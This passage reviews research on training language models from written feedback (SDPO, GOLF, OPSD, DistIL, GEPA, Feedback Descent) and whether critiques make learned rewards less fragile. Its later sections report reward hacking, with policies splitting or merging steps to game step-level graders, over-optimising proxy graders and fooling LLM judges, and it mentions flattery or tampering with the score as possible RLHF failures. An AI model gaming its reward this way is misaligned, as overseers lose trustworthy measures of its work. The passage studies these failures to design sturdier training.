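Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, needs no second answer. The model reads its first answer again with feedback in the prompt, and training compares the probabilities it gives each token with and without the feedback. The advantage of a token is

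log π(token | prompt, feedback, text so far) − log π(token | prompt, text so far).

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its second number, so the fix is to remove the "+ 1". When the model recomputes the probability of each token in its code with this feedback in context, the probabilities change sharply at the mistake and hardly at all elsewhere. If the probability of the plus sign fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its advantage would be ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. A token whose probability didn't change would get an advantage of zero. Under GRPO, every token in the answer would get the same advantage.

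SDPO calculates advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, including those the model didn't write, so in principle it can also correct an omission. Once the model is given a comment about the missing denial, words that introduce the denial should become more likely where they would fit in the summary.

The teacher is the copy of the model that receives the feedback, and the student is the copy that doesn't. The two share weights, so the target moves as the student trains. Hübotter and colleagues steadied the target by using a slow-moving average of the student's weights for the teacher. This raised the best accuracy on their coding test from 36.1% to 49.3%.

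That test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. The feedback was error messages and failed tests from running the code, and the teacher also saw one of the model's own successful attempts when there was one. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generations.

Error messages alone did not produce this lead. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with the program's output alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone and 48.3% with both. Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers, a method close to ILF, gave 42.7%. SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Its lead grew with model size, and GRPO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an older model.

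### Corrected answers for groups that all fail

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced GOLF, which uses critiques to get a training signal where GRPO gets none. The model reads all its failed answers to a prompt and their critiques, then writes a new group of answers. If every original answer failed and a new one succeeds, the new one replaces a randomly chosen failure. The original group's rewards then differ, so the group produces an update. GOLF also rewards the model for writing good corrections.

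The main experiments used ordinary chat prompts, whose answers a program cannot check. Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques and supplied the reward by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4o. This setup is closer to RLHF than training on mathematics problems is, although the reward model had not been trained on human comparisons for this purpose. On three chat benchmarks, GOLF needed 2.1 to 2.3 times fewer training steps to match the final score of GRPO trained with the same kind of reward.

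Huang and colleagues call this a 2.2-fold improvement in sample efficiency. But a GOLF step can involve twice as many answers, because the model writes a second group after reading the critiques, so the gain per answer could be close to zero. The final scores are better evidence for the method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 50.2 over five benchmarks with GOLF and 40.9 with the best alternative, which also used critiques but showed the model only one failed answer at a time. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF led by 2.2 points. Removing the critiques lowered the average chat score by 18.9%, and removing the other failed answers lowered it by 12.2%.

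Huang and colleagues also ran the LiveCodeBench comparison, using feedback from programs. GOLF scored 47.7%, SDPO 47.5% and GRPO 44.1%. SDPO's lead over GRPO was 3.4 points, less than half the 7.6 points Hübotter and colleagues had reported.

### A retest on unseen problems

Both LiveCodeBench comparisons used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. The researchers withheld half of each problem's tests during training, so the evaluation could detect programs that passed only the training tests, but not whether a model had just learned solutions to these particular problems.

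*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) divided the problems into two equal sets and trained on only one. It ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps on three models, with four random seeds each. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
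|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Models trained with SDPO improved substantially on the training problems and got worse on the others. Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's early lead over GRPO on the training problems at 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models. SDPO also left the models with fewer distinct solutions to each problem, which is consistent with memorisation.

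But GRPO also improved only modestly on unseen problems. These were half of the 131 problems, or about 65, so its gains amount to two or three problems per run. On Qwen3-8B, it gained about 21 points on the training problems and under 4 on the rest, so most of what it learned was also specific to problems it had seen. Some overfitting is unsurprising with so few training problems, and the experiment doesn't establish how SDPO would do with thousands.

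The retest also covered multiple-choice science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw another of the model's own correct answers and no written criticism. Here SDPO's gains did carry over to new questions in the same domain. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over five domains rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy on tool use fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although the result varied widely between seeds. SDPO did better than GRPO in the other domains only when the model was trained on tool use.

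Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to single hard problems, updating the model after each failed attempt until it found a solution. The objection about memorising doesn't apply here, because the goal was to solve that one problem and the model didn't need to learn anything general. SDPO reached a given chance of success with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. The model had no successful attempt to copy, so the text from the program must have helped.

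### A reference solution that made no difference

The second method in the retest was On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026. OPSD shows the teacher a worked solution from the dataset instead of feedback on the student's answer. The teacher also had the advantage of Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The student had this mode off and answered directly.

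Adhinarta and colleagues varied the two advantages separately. They gave the teacher the right solution, the solution to a different problem or no solution. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, with the student's thinking off. Accuracy before training was 19.3%.

| Teacher | Right solution | Another problem's solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 33.1% | 33.2% | 44.6% |
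| Thinking off | 19.5% | 19.1% | 20.4% |

The student improved only when the teacher was in thinking mode, and the correct solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. OPSD mostly taught the model to reason at length in direct-answer mode, which it could already do in thinking mode. Some students also wrote the end-of-reasoning marker without having started a reasoning section.

Adhinarta and colleagues then compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise reward on unseen problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On the coding problems with Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. On mathematics, all 24 versions of OPSD tested on Qwen3 models had negative scores. But the versions with a thinking teacher had negative scores despite large gains in direct-answer accuracy,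 so the measure doesn't reliably predict the result of a full training run.

The retest undermines the main results for SDPO and OPSD, but it applies less directly to GOLF and the methods of Song and colleagues. Those use a reward to decide whether the model should imitate a corrected answer, whereas SDPO and OPSD train it to imitate the teacher without that check. Song and colleagues also tested on separate mathematics problems and found small gains. GOLF's coding result has the same weakness as SDPO's.

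### Why a better-informed teacher can fail

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, found an even clearer failure. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with a teacher that saw a successful attempt at the same question. Again, the feedback was one of the model's own attempts, selected by checking the final answer. For much of the training, the model got almost nothing right. It repeated stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question, which Yang and colleagues call decoding collapse.

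The teacher was often better than the student, so a bad teacher doesn't explain this. Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher behaves as though it has already found the evidence, because the evidence is in its prompt, while the student still has to search for it. Copying the teacher's confidence doesn't help with the search. The problem can also make itself worse, because each lesson requires at least one successful attempt, so the model has less to learn from as its accuracy falls.

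Using a slow-moving average for the teacher, as SDPO does, prevented the worst of this. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.114 to 0.206, still far below the 0.348 that GRPO achieved. Adding the self-distillation loss to GRPO worsened its results.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the teacher reacts to mistakes. They had language models mark the sentences where Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning first went wrong, and kept only the marks that two other models accepted. Then they measured how the teacher's predictions changed just after the first mistake, relative to correct passages in the same answer. The table below shows the results for Knights and Knaves, in standard deviations. A useful teacher should have a positive number in the first column and a negative one in the second.

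| Text shown to the teacher | Size of the reaction at the mistake | Change in the probability of the student's words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.2's critique | +0.75 | −0.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B's own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 |

When given only the reference solution, the teacher reacted no more strongly to mistakes than to correct reasoning. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires comparing the answer with the solution step by step, which a model can do when it writes a critique but not when it only assigns probabilities to existing text. GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same reference solution, so the improvement came from turning that solution into specific criticism.

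They also split each critique into a quotation of the faulty sentence and a reason why it is wrong. Without the reason, the probability of the student's words dropped by only 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 for the full critique. So a critique that only points to a mistake is much less useful for correcting it.

Robert and Qader's August 2026 review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, classifies failures like these as collapse, the gradual narrowing of the ways of reasoning a model can produce. It names three things developers can adjust: which tokens the training acts on and how, what the teacher sees, and how the teacher changes over time. It also warns against trusting small gains. AIME, a popular mathematics test, has thirty questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points, and scores from different random seeds can differ by 15 points. Song and colleagues' improvement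 on AIME24 from 5.8% to 8.8% is therefore too small to be evidence either way.

OPSD has a denser training signal than GRPO, but each step takes longer. Robert and Qader cite timings of 20.6 seconds for an OPSD step and 11.2 seconds for a GRPO step on Qwen3-8B with the same budget. OPSD's advantage is that it needs fewer steps.

### Critiques, a different loss and a reward

Maniparambil and colleagues tried giving critiques to the teacher during training. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles with up to eight people, then tested it on 300 puzzles with nine to eleven. GRPO alone scored 50.9%. Adding a teacher given critiques from GPT-5-mini raised this to 56.4%, while adding one given the reference solution instead raised it to 56.7%. Using both gave 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote its own critiques.

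The student's own critiques provided two-thirds of the extra gain, which is some evidence of how much a strong critic matters. But the student, like GPT-5-mini, could see the solution when it wrote them, and with only 300 test puzzles, differences of 3 or 4 points could be chance. The result for the reference solution also fits poorly with the diagnosis above, because a teacher that supposedly couldn't find mistakes helped as much as one that could. Having the student write the critiques took only 6% of the training time.

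Another fix is to change the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that moving a student towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Like RLHF, SDPO puts the policy first in the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ teacher), so it mainly penalises outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability.

| | Excellent answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward |
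|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 70% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Student after a small SDPO-style step | 7% | 62% | 31% | 0.38 |

The teacher is better on average, but it almost never gives the mediocre answer. The step therefore mainly makes the student less likely to give that answer, and more of the lost probability goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one.

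Their method, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy with the teacher first:

−Σ teacher(token) × log π(token), summed over possible tokens.

For a small step, this moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's. Moving a tenth of the way would give 9.5%, 63.5% and 27%, with an average reward of 0.41. If the teacher is better on average, such a step always helps. The name comes from DAgger, an older method in which an expert advises a learner on the situations the learner reaches. DistIL needs only samples from the teacher, so a person could in principle be the teacher.

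DistIL also differs from SDPO in which tokens it adjusts. SDPO adjusts each token according to the disagreement at that position, so it can miss an early choice that looks harmless but causes problems later. DistIL passes later disagreements back to the earlier tokens that led to them.

Agrawal and colleagues report that DistIL beat SDPO, OPSD and GRPO on science, coding and hard mathematics, with feedback that ranged from correct final answers to program traces and full solutions. It was also steadier over long runs in science. Adhinarta and colleagues did not retest DistIL. The version of OPSD they tested already put the teacher first in its divergence, and its reference solutions still made no difference, so the direction of the loss can't be the whole remedy. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher is better at the student's own task, but the search agent's teacher was better only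 at answering questions with the evidence already in view.

The remaining fix is to use the reward to determine whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to determine which tokens change most. Several of the later methods that Adhinarta and colleagues list work this way. Simply mixing the two signals is less reliable. It made the search agent worse, and when Hübotter and colleagues combined SDPO with GRPO, the combination clearly beat SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter model but did slightly worse on an 8-billion-parameter one.

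## Can feedback improve prompts and other text without changing the model's weights?

Developers can also use feedback to rewrite the text a model works from, usually its prompt, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the prompt is "Summarise this post", and a commenter points out that the summary of the boyfriend post leaves out his earlier denial. A second language model, the editor, could add "Mention anything the writer has already tried" to the prompt. This rule would apply to every post, whereas under ILF the comment would lead to one corrected summary for the model to imitate.

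*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gives a general form for such methods. Slightly simplified, it is

next prompt = accept(current prompt + proposed edit),

where the edit depends on feedback from running the current prompt, and "accept" is a test that the new prompt has to pass. The test matters because a new rule can do damage. According to *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026), Wu and colleagues observed in 2024 that revising a prompt only from its failures can break cases it used to handle. The rule above, for instance, might lead the model to invent something when the writer hasn't tried anything.

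The same loop works for programs, drawings written as code and molecules written as strings of letters.

### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, proposed a simple version:

1. An editor model reads the best version so far, along with all the feedback from earlier rounds, and writes a new version.
2. An evaluator compares the two versions, picks the better one and explains why.
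3. The program adds the explanation to the feedback history, whichever version won.
4. If the new version won, it becomes the best so far, and the loop repeats.

They tried this on drug design, where the aim is to find a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein. Docking software simulates the binding, and the score is

binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness),

with drug-likeness between 0 and 1. A post by the same researchers, Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, compares two molecules. One has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, so it scores 5.0. The other, with 7.1 and 0.714, scores 4.2. These scores rank the molecules but don't suggest what to try next. The full feedback also lists chemical properties, including that the first molecule has no basic amine, a group that helps the second one bind. An obvious next step is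 to keep the first molecule's framework and add a basic amine.

Across six proteins, Feedback Descent's best molecules scored 9.9 on average, compared with 8.9 for REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the docking simulation on average. That figure excludes calls to the editor model. The editor also had knowledge that REINVENT lacked, from pretraining on chemistry text, a description of the protein, and comparisons with known compounds.

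A better test of the feedback itself is to keep the editor and change what it reads.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full explanations | 9.9 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.2 |
| None (independent samples) | 8.1 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.8 |

Feedback that gave only which molecule won was hardly better than no feedback, so the content of the explanations seems to matter a great deal. The size of the effect is less certain, because nearly half of the gap between the first two rows comes from a single protein. In another test, shuffling 25% of the explanations did more harm than shuffling 50% on two of three proteins, which suggests that scores vary a lot between runs.

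Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why explanations should help. Suppose quality depends on d independent features. If a search draws N random candidates and keeps the best, the remaining error shrinks roughly as N^(−2/d). With 20 features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many draws. If feedback points on average in the direction of improvement, the number of steps need not depend on d. They present this as motivation, since real comments aren't guaranteed to point that way. Reinforcement learning also does better than random drawing, because it learns from earlier scores.

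### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed a more elaborate loop for prompts. It keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single best one:

1. The program scores the starting prompt on a validation set.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training tasks, recording the outputs, the scores and any text that the evaluation produced, such as error messages.
3. An editor model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
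4. The program runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool and gets a score on the whole validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best validation average.

The second step favours variety when choosing a prompt to edit. Suppose prompt A is the only one to solve three of the validation tasks, and prompt B is the only one to solve a fourth. B has a much lower average, but the program still picks it a quarter of the time, because B may contain an idea that A lacks. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt.

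In PUPA, one of these benchmarks, a trusted model has to rewrite a user's request so that an outside model can help without receiving any personal information. The starting prompt asked for a "privacy-preserving request", gave no further guidance, and scored 82.3. A revised prompt scored 91.0. It told the model to replace names, dates, places and links with general terms, and to work out what kind of help the user wanted so that the rewritten request would still get it. A later revision scored 94.4 and included lessons from particular cases, such as writing "an interdisciplinary health minor" in place of a course code.

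The feedback text for this task contained only two scores, one for the quality of the answer and one for leaked information, so the editor must have worked out most of the rules by reading the model's attempts. On other tasks the feedback contained much more. For HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, it named the relevant articles the model had failed to find.

### What the savings in rollouts measure

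The table gives test scores for Qwen3-8B. HoVer requires finding articles to check a claim, IFBench tests precise instruction-following, and the last two benchmarks cover mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 7,051 |
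| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 3,593 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | – | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | – | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of six benchmarks, and by an average of 5.9 points across all six. The paper's headline claim is that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the full search ran for 3,593 rollouts, and nobody could have known after 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Counting whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. IFBench is also a poor benchmark for measuring savings, because GRPO left the model slightly worse there than before training.

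GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, to choose between prompts. Only 79 to 737 rollouts per benchmark supplied the feedback that led to its best prompts. So the search could be made to use fewer rollouts, although the validation examples would still need answers or a grader.

GRPO may have done badly partly because of how it was set up. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues note that recent work has used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is fairly low. Training ran for 500 steps and accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. If both numbers count the same kind of step, the weights changed only 25 times. Most runs also trained a small set of added weights instead of the full model, though the gap was similar with full training on a version of HoVer. Lee and colleagues took their GRPO scores from the GEPA paper, so Feedback Descent's wins over GRPO on prompts are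 not independent evidence that GRPO does worse.

Developers can edit prompts even when they can't access a model's weights, and GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. A prompt written for one model can also help another. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### Two studies in which editing prompts did worse

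Song and colleagues used Feedback Descent as a baseline for their critique-based training methods, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last two rows of the table are scores out of ten from a judge model, and the other rows are percentages. The names in brackets are training sets.

| Test | Before | GRPO | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
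| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 3.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 41.5 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 42.4 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 |

Feedback Descent had essentially no effect on the three puzzles, helped a little in mathematics and clearly beat GRPO on stories, but it scored below the untrained model on WritingBench. Training in that test used only stories, and Feedback Descent's prompt probably came from the same story-writing task, so its instructions could easily make something like a business report worse.

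The Feedback Descent baseline was fairly small. Song and colleagues wrote their own version, because no public code existed, and ran it for five rounds. It learned from 200 puzzles, 64 mathematics problems or 20 writing prompts, while GRPO had 19,800 puzzles to train on. They found that adding examples didn't help much, but they don't report trying more rounds, and the original molecule search ran for 1,000.

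*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tested GEPA-style prompt optimisation on two tasks that programs can't check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. Reinforcement learning on up to about 100,000 of the expert's scores raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Prompt optimisation achieved none of the gain for stories and 25% of the gain for plans, or about 4.5 points.

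It achieved a quarter of the gain with only hundreds to thousands of expert judgements, which is quite efficient per judgement, though the final result was much worse. The study concludes that the best performance requires changing the weights. It covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

### Drawing out ability or adding it

These results suggest that editing a prompt can bring out abilities a model already has, but that teaching it a new skill requires changing its weights. A prompt can tell a model to check every statement in a Knights and Knaves puzzle, but the model still has to make the deductions correctly. Song and colleagues also take the puzzle results as a sign that changing the weights matters.

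GEPA's results fit this fairly well. Its largest gains with Qwen3-8B were on HotpotQA and HoVer. In one step of the HotpotQA system, the starting prompt instructed the model to produce a query from a question and a summary, but didn't include the query's purpose. GEPA added that the query should find articles the first search had missed. The model could presumably write such a query before. A mathematics problem already states the task, so there is less for a prompt to explain, and GEPA gained only 3 to 5 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. GRPO gained 10.7 points on AIME, its largest improvement on any benchmark, but its 6-point lead over GEPA there amounts to less than two questions because the test is so short.

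Prompt optimisation can also fail on hard puzzles because the candidate prompts all score about the same. *p1* (2026) finds that the success of prompt optimisation depends on how rewards vary. If every prompt the editor tries solves about 5% of the puzzles, the search has almost no basis for choosing among them. GRPO has a similar problem when every answer in a group fails.

Other evidence fits less well. In an early experiment, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for a specialised AMD chip, with feedback that included passages from technical manuals chosen to match the compiler's errors. The code's average use of the chip's vector hardware rose from 4% to 31%. With one of the resulting prompts, GPT-4o reached 27% without any further lookups in the manuals. The model probably didn't know much of this material beforehand, so a prompt can evidently supply missing facts, though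 it may not be able to supply practice. GPT-4.1 mini also gained 10 points on AIME from a better prompt, so a stronger model may have more mathematical ability for a prompt to draw out.

The two story-writing results are harder to reconcile. Both studies used models of about 8 billion parameters and a strong model as judge, yet editing the prompt beat GRPO in one and produced no improvement in the other. There are two possible explanations, though neither study tested them. Qwen3-8B, which reasoned before writing, may already have been doing about as well as any prompt could make it. Or the judges may have favored different qualities, and only one judge's preferences were easy to put into instructions.

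GRPO may also not have taught the model a new skill. The untrained model could already solve a few of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so training may mainly have made it more reliable. The evidence therefore supports, with moderate confidence, the narrower claim that training a model's weights has helped much more than rewriting its prompt when the model understands a task but rarely carries it out correctly. For a firmer conclusion, a study would need to give both kinds of method the same model, written feedback and number of rollouts, and run each until it stopped improving, and none of these studies did all of that.

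## Does written feedback escape the fragility of reward functions?

The researchers who proposed ILF also argued for it on safety grounds in 2023. RLHF rewards finished outputs, so the model could learn to raise its score in any way that works, such as flattering the user or, in an extreme case, breaking into the computer that records the score. In ILF, a written comment describes what to change, and the model is trained to imitate the revised output. The researchers called this process-based feedback because it guides how each training step changes the model, instead of only judging the result.

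A comment can give the reason for a preference, which a comparison leaves out, and training a model to imitate corrected outputs doesn't optimise it for the highest score. Developers can have either advantage without the other. They can fit a reward model to comments and optimise hard against it, or they can train a model to imitate outputs that people picked without explaining why. The ILF experiments measured the quality of summaries and programs, so they did not test whether ILF resists gaming.

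The researchers also hoped people would comment on the steps of longer tasks, such as research. Rewarding each step, unlike commenting on it, gives the policy a new score to exploit. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes two ways a policy did this when a model graded each step of a solution. One version of the reward included the fraction of correct steps, and the policy split simple operations into many small steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, splitting each correct step into three raises the fraction from 75% to 90% without fixing the mistake. Another version divided the reward by the number of steps, and the policy put its whole solution into one step.

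### How hard the methods push on a score

ILF also uses a score to choose among five refinements of each summary. The score was a poor guide to which was best, but its errors can do little damage when there are only five options. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, the choice shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of about ln 5 − 4/5, or 0.8 nats.

For a rough comparison, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small models on school mathematics. Another language model provided the reward by judging whether each answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer. In two pairings of policy and judge, the policy had moved 5 to 16 nats by the time the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way to its maximum.

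More training greatly widened the gap between acceptance and accuracy. One 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers to new problems at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The strongest judge was more reliable, but it still accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Training on the correct answers didn't detectably help the smaller policy either, so the judges' errors explain the falls in accuracy but not the lack of improvement.

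ILF therefore probably resists gaming mostly because it optimises so little. Picking the best of five answers with an ordinary reward model should be about as safe. Later methods optimise much harder. Song and colleagues reward the answers that follow a critique, GOLF gets its reward on chat prompts from a model that compares answers, and the feedback-conditional policy used a model's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. Written feedback helps these methods find or recognise better answers, but a score still affects what the model learns. This does little harm when the score comes from checking against a known solution, but when it comes from a model's rating, the model being trained can again learn to exploit errors in the scoring.

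### Repairing the reward with critiques

The most direct test of both data efficiency and fragility is *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton. Their method assumes that over-optimisation will happen and uses written critiques to repair the reward:

1. Train the policy with reinforcement learning on the scores of a proxy grader.
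2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's written critiques of the current policy's outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy grader, and continue training.

Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, the same tasks used to test prompt optimisation. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans, each standing in for a human expert who can judge outputs well but can't read 100,000 of them. The proxy grader started as the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

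Ye and Benton measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(score with the method − starting score) / (best score − starting score).

Training directly on the expert's scores gave the best result, gaining 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. A method that recovered 35% of the gap for stories therefore gained about 14 points. The table shows the main results, including the reduction in expert judgements relative to direct training.

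| Proxy grader | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: fewer expert judgements | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: fewer expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grading prompt | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Prompt with a rubric | up to 35% | 50 times | 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuned, small dataset | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Fine-tuned, large dataset | 100% | 3 times | 100% | – |

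A rubric is a list of written grading criteria. A strong model wrote each one after reading ten outputs and the expert's and proxy grader's assessments. The researchers generated many rubrics and combined the three whose scores best matched the expert's. The run on stories used about 3,000 expert judgements, most of them to compare rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. On plans, the rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt.

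Giving the proxy grader five complete examples of the expert's grading was mostly ineffective. Its scores could match the expert's well at first, but the policy over-optimised against them faster than against the rubrics. Using separate examples for each story prompt recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 judgements, but this didn't help with plans. Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative outputs for the expert to criticise, such as those on which the proxy grader disagreed with itself, but this did no better than choosing at random.

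Fine-tuning the proxy grader on the expert's written assessments worked much better. The smallest run on stories started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update, and the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000. Small amounts of data initially made the grader worse, so the method needs a large first batch.

The savings are measured against having the expert score every output during training. Nobody does this with human experts, and RLHF already avoids it by fitting a reward model. So "20 times fewer" is not a saving over RLHF. The workload would also still be large for human experts. If reading and criticising each story took 20 minutes, the first 3,000 critiques would take 1,000 hours.

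### Scores alone and full critiques

In another run on stories, which is closer to a comparison with RLHF, Ye and Benton trained a proxy grader to predict the expert's scores and discarded everything the expert had written. The grader had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, yet the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Each update restored the agreement between the grader's scores and the expert's, but it then collapsed again. The grader trained on full assessments was updated only every 800 steps and still recovered the whole gap.

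Training on the expert's comments, with or without the scores, recovered about 80% of the gap using the smallest dataset, which had 15% as many expert judgements as the scores-only run.

This is good evidence that written judgements can make a learned reward less fragile. But the scores-only grader scored each story immediately, through an added output layer, while the others wrote an assessment first. Some of their advantage may have come from this reasoning rather than from training on the expert's written judgements. The experiment needed a third kind of grader that reasoned first but learned only from scores.

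Even the better graders eventually became unreliable. In a separate test, the researchers trained new copies of the story-writing policy from the start, using graders from different rounds. The graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not. People still have to collect new written feedback as the policy changes, as they do with comparisons in RLHF.

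Predicting when a grader will fail is also difficult. If each training step raises an output's probability in proportion to the proxy grader's advantage for it, the expert's average score should change by roughly

η × average(expert score × proxy advantage),

where η is the size of the step. A positive correlation between the two graders should therefore mean that training helps. In practice, this estimate usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that it misses sudden failures, such as stories that become incoherent or far too long.

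The study used few tasks and runs, and it made the scores-only comparison only for stories. The expert was also a model, whose critiques are probably more consistent than a person's and easier for another model to learn from. Because the final evaluation also used a model, a policy might learn to fool the proxy grader and the expert in the same way.

### Judges that reason before scoring

This happened in a larger experiment on ordinary chat prompts. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

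Every policy trained on a judge that scored without reasoning first ended up gaming it. That judge's scores were near the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained on the reasoning judges.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of outputs didn't predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold judge.

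Liu and colleagues also tested a kind of judge missing from the stories experiment, one that reasoned before scoring but learned only from whether its scores matched. Policies gamed it much as they gamed the judges that didn't reason. So the benefit seems to come from learning the expert's written reasoning, not just from writing something before the score.

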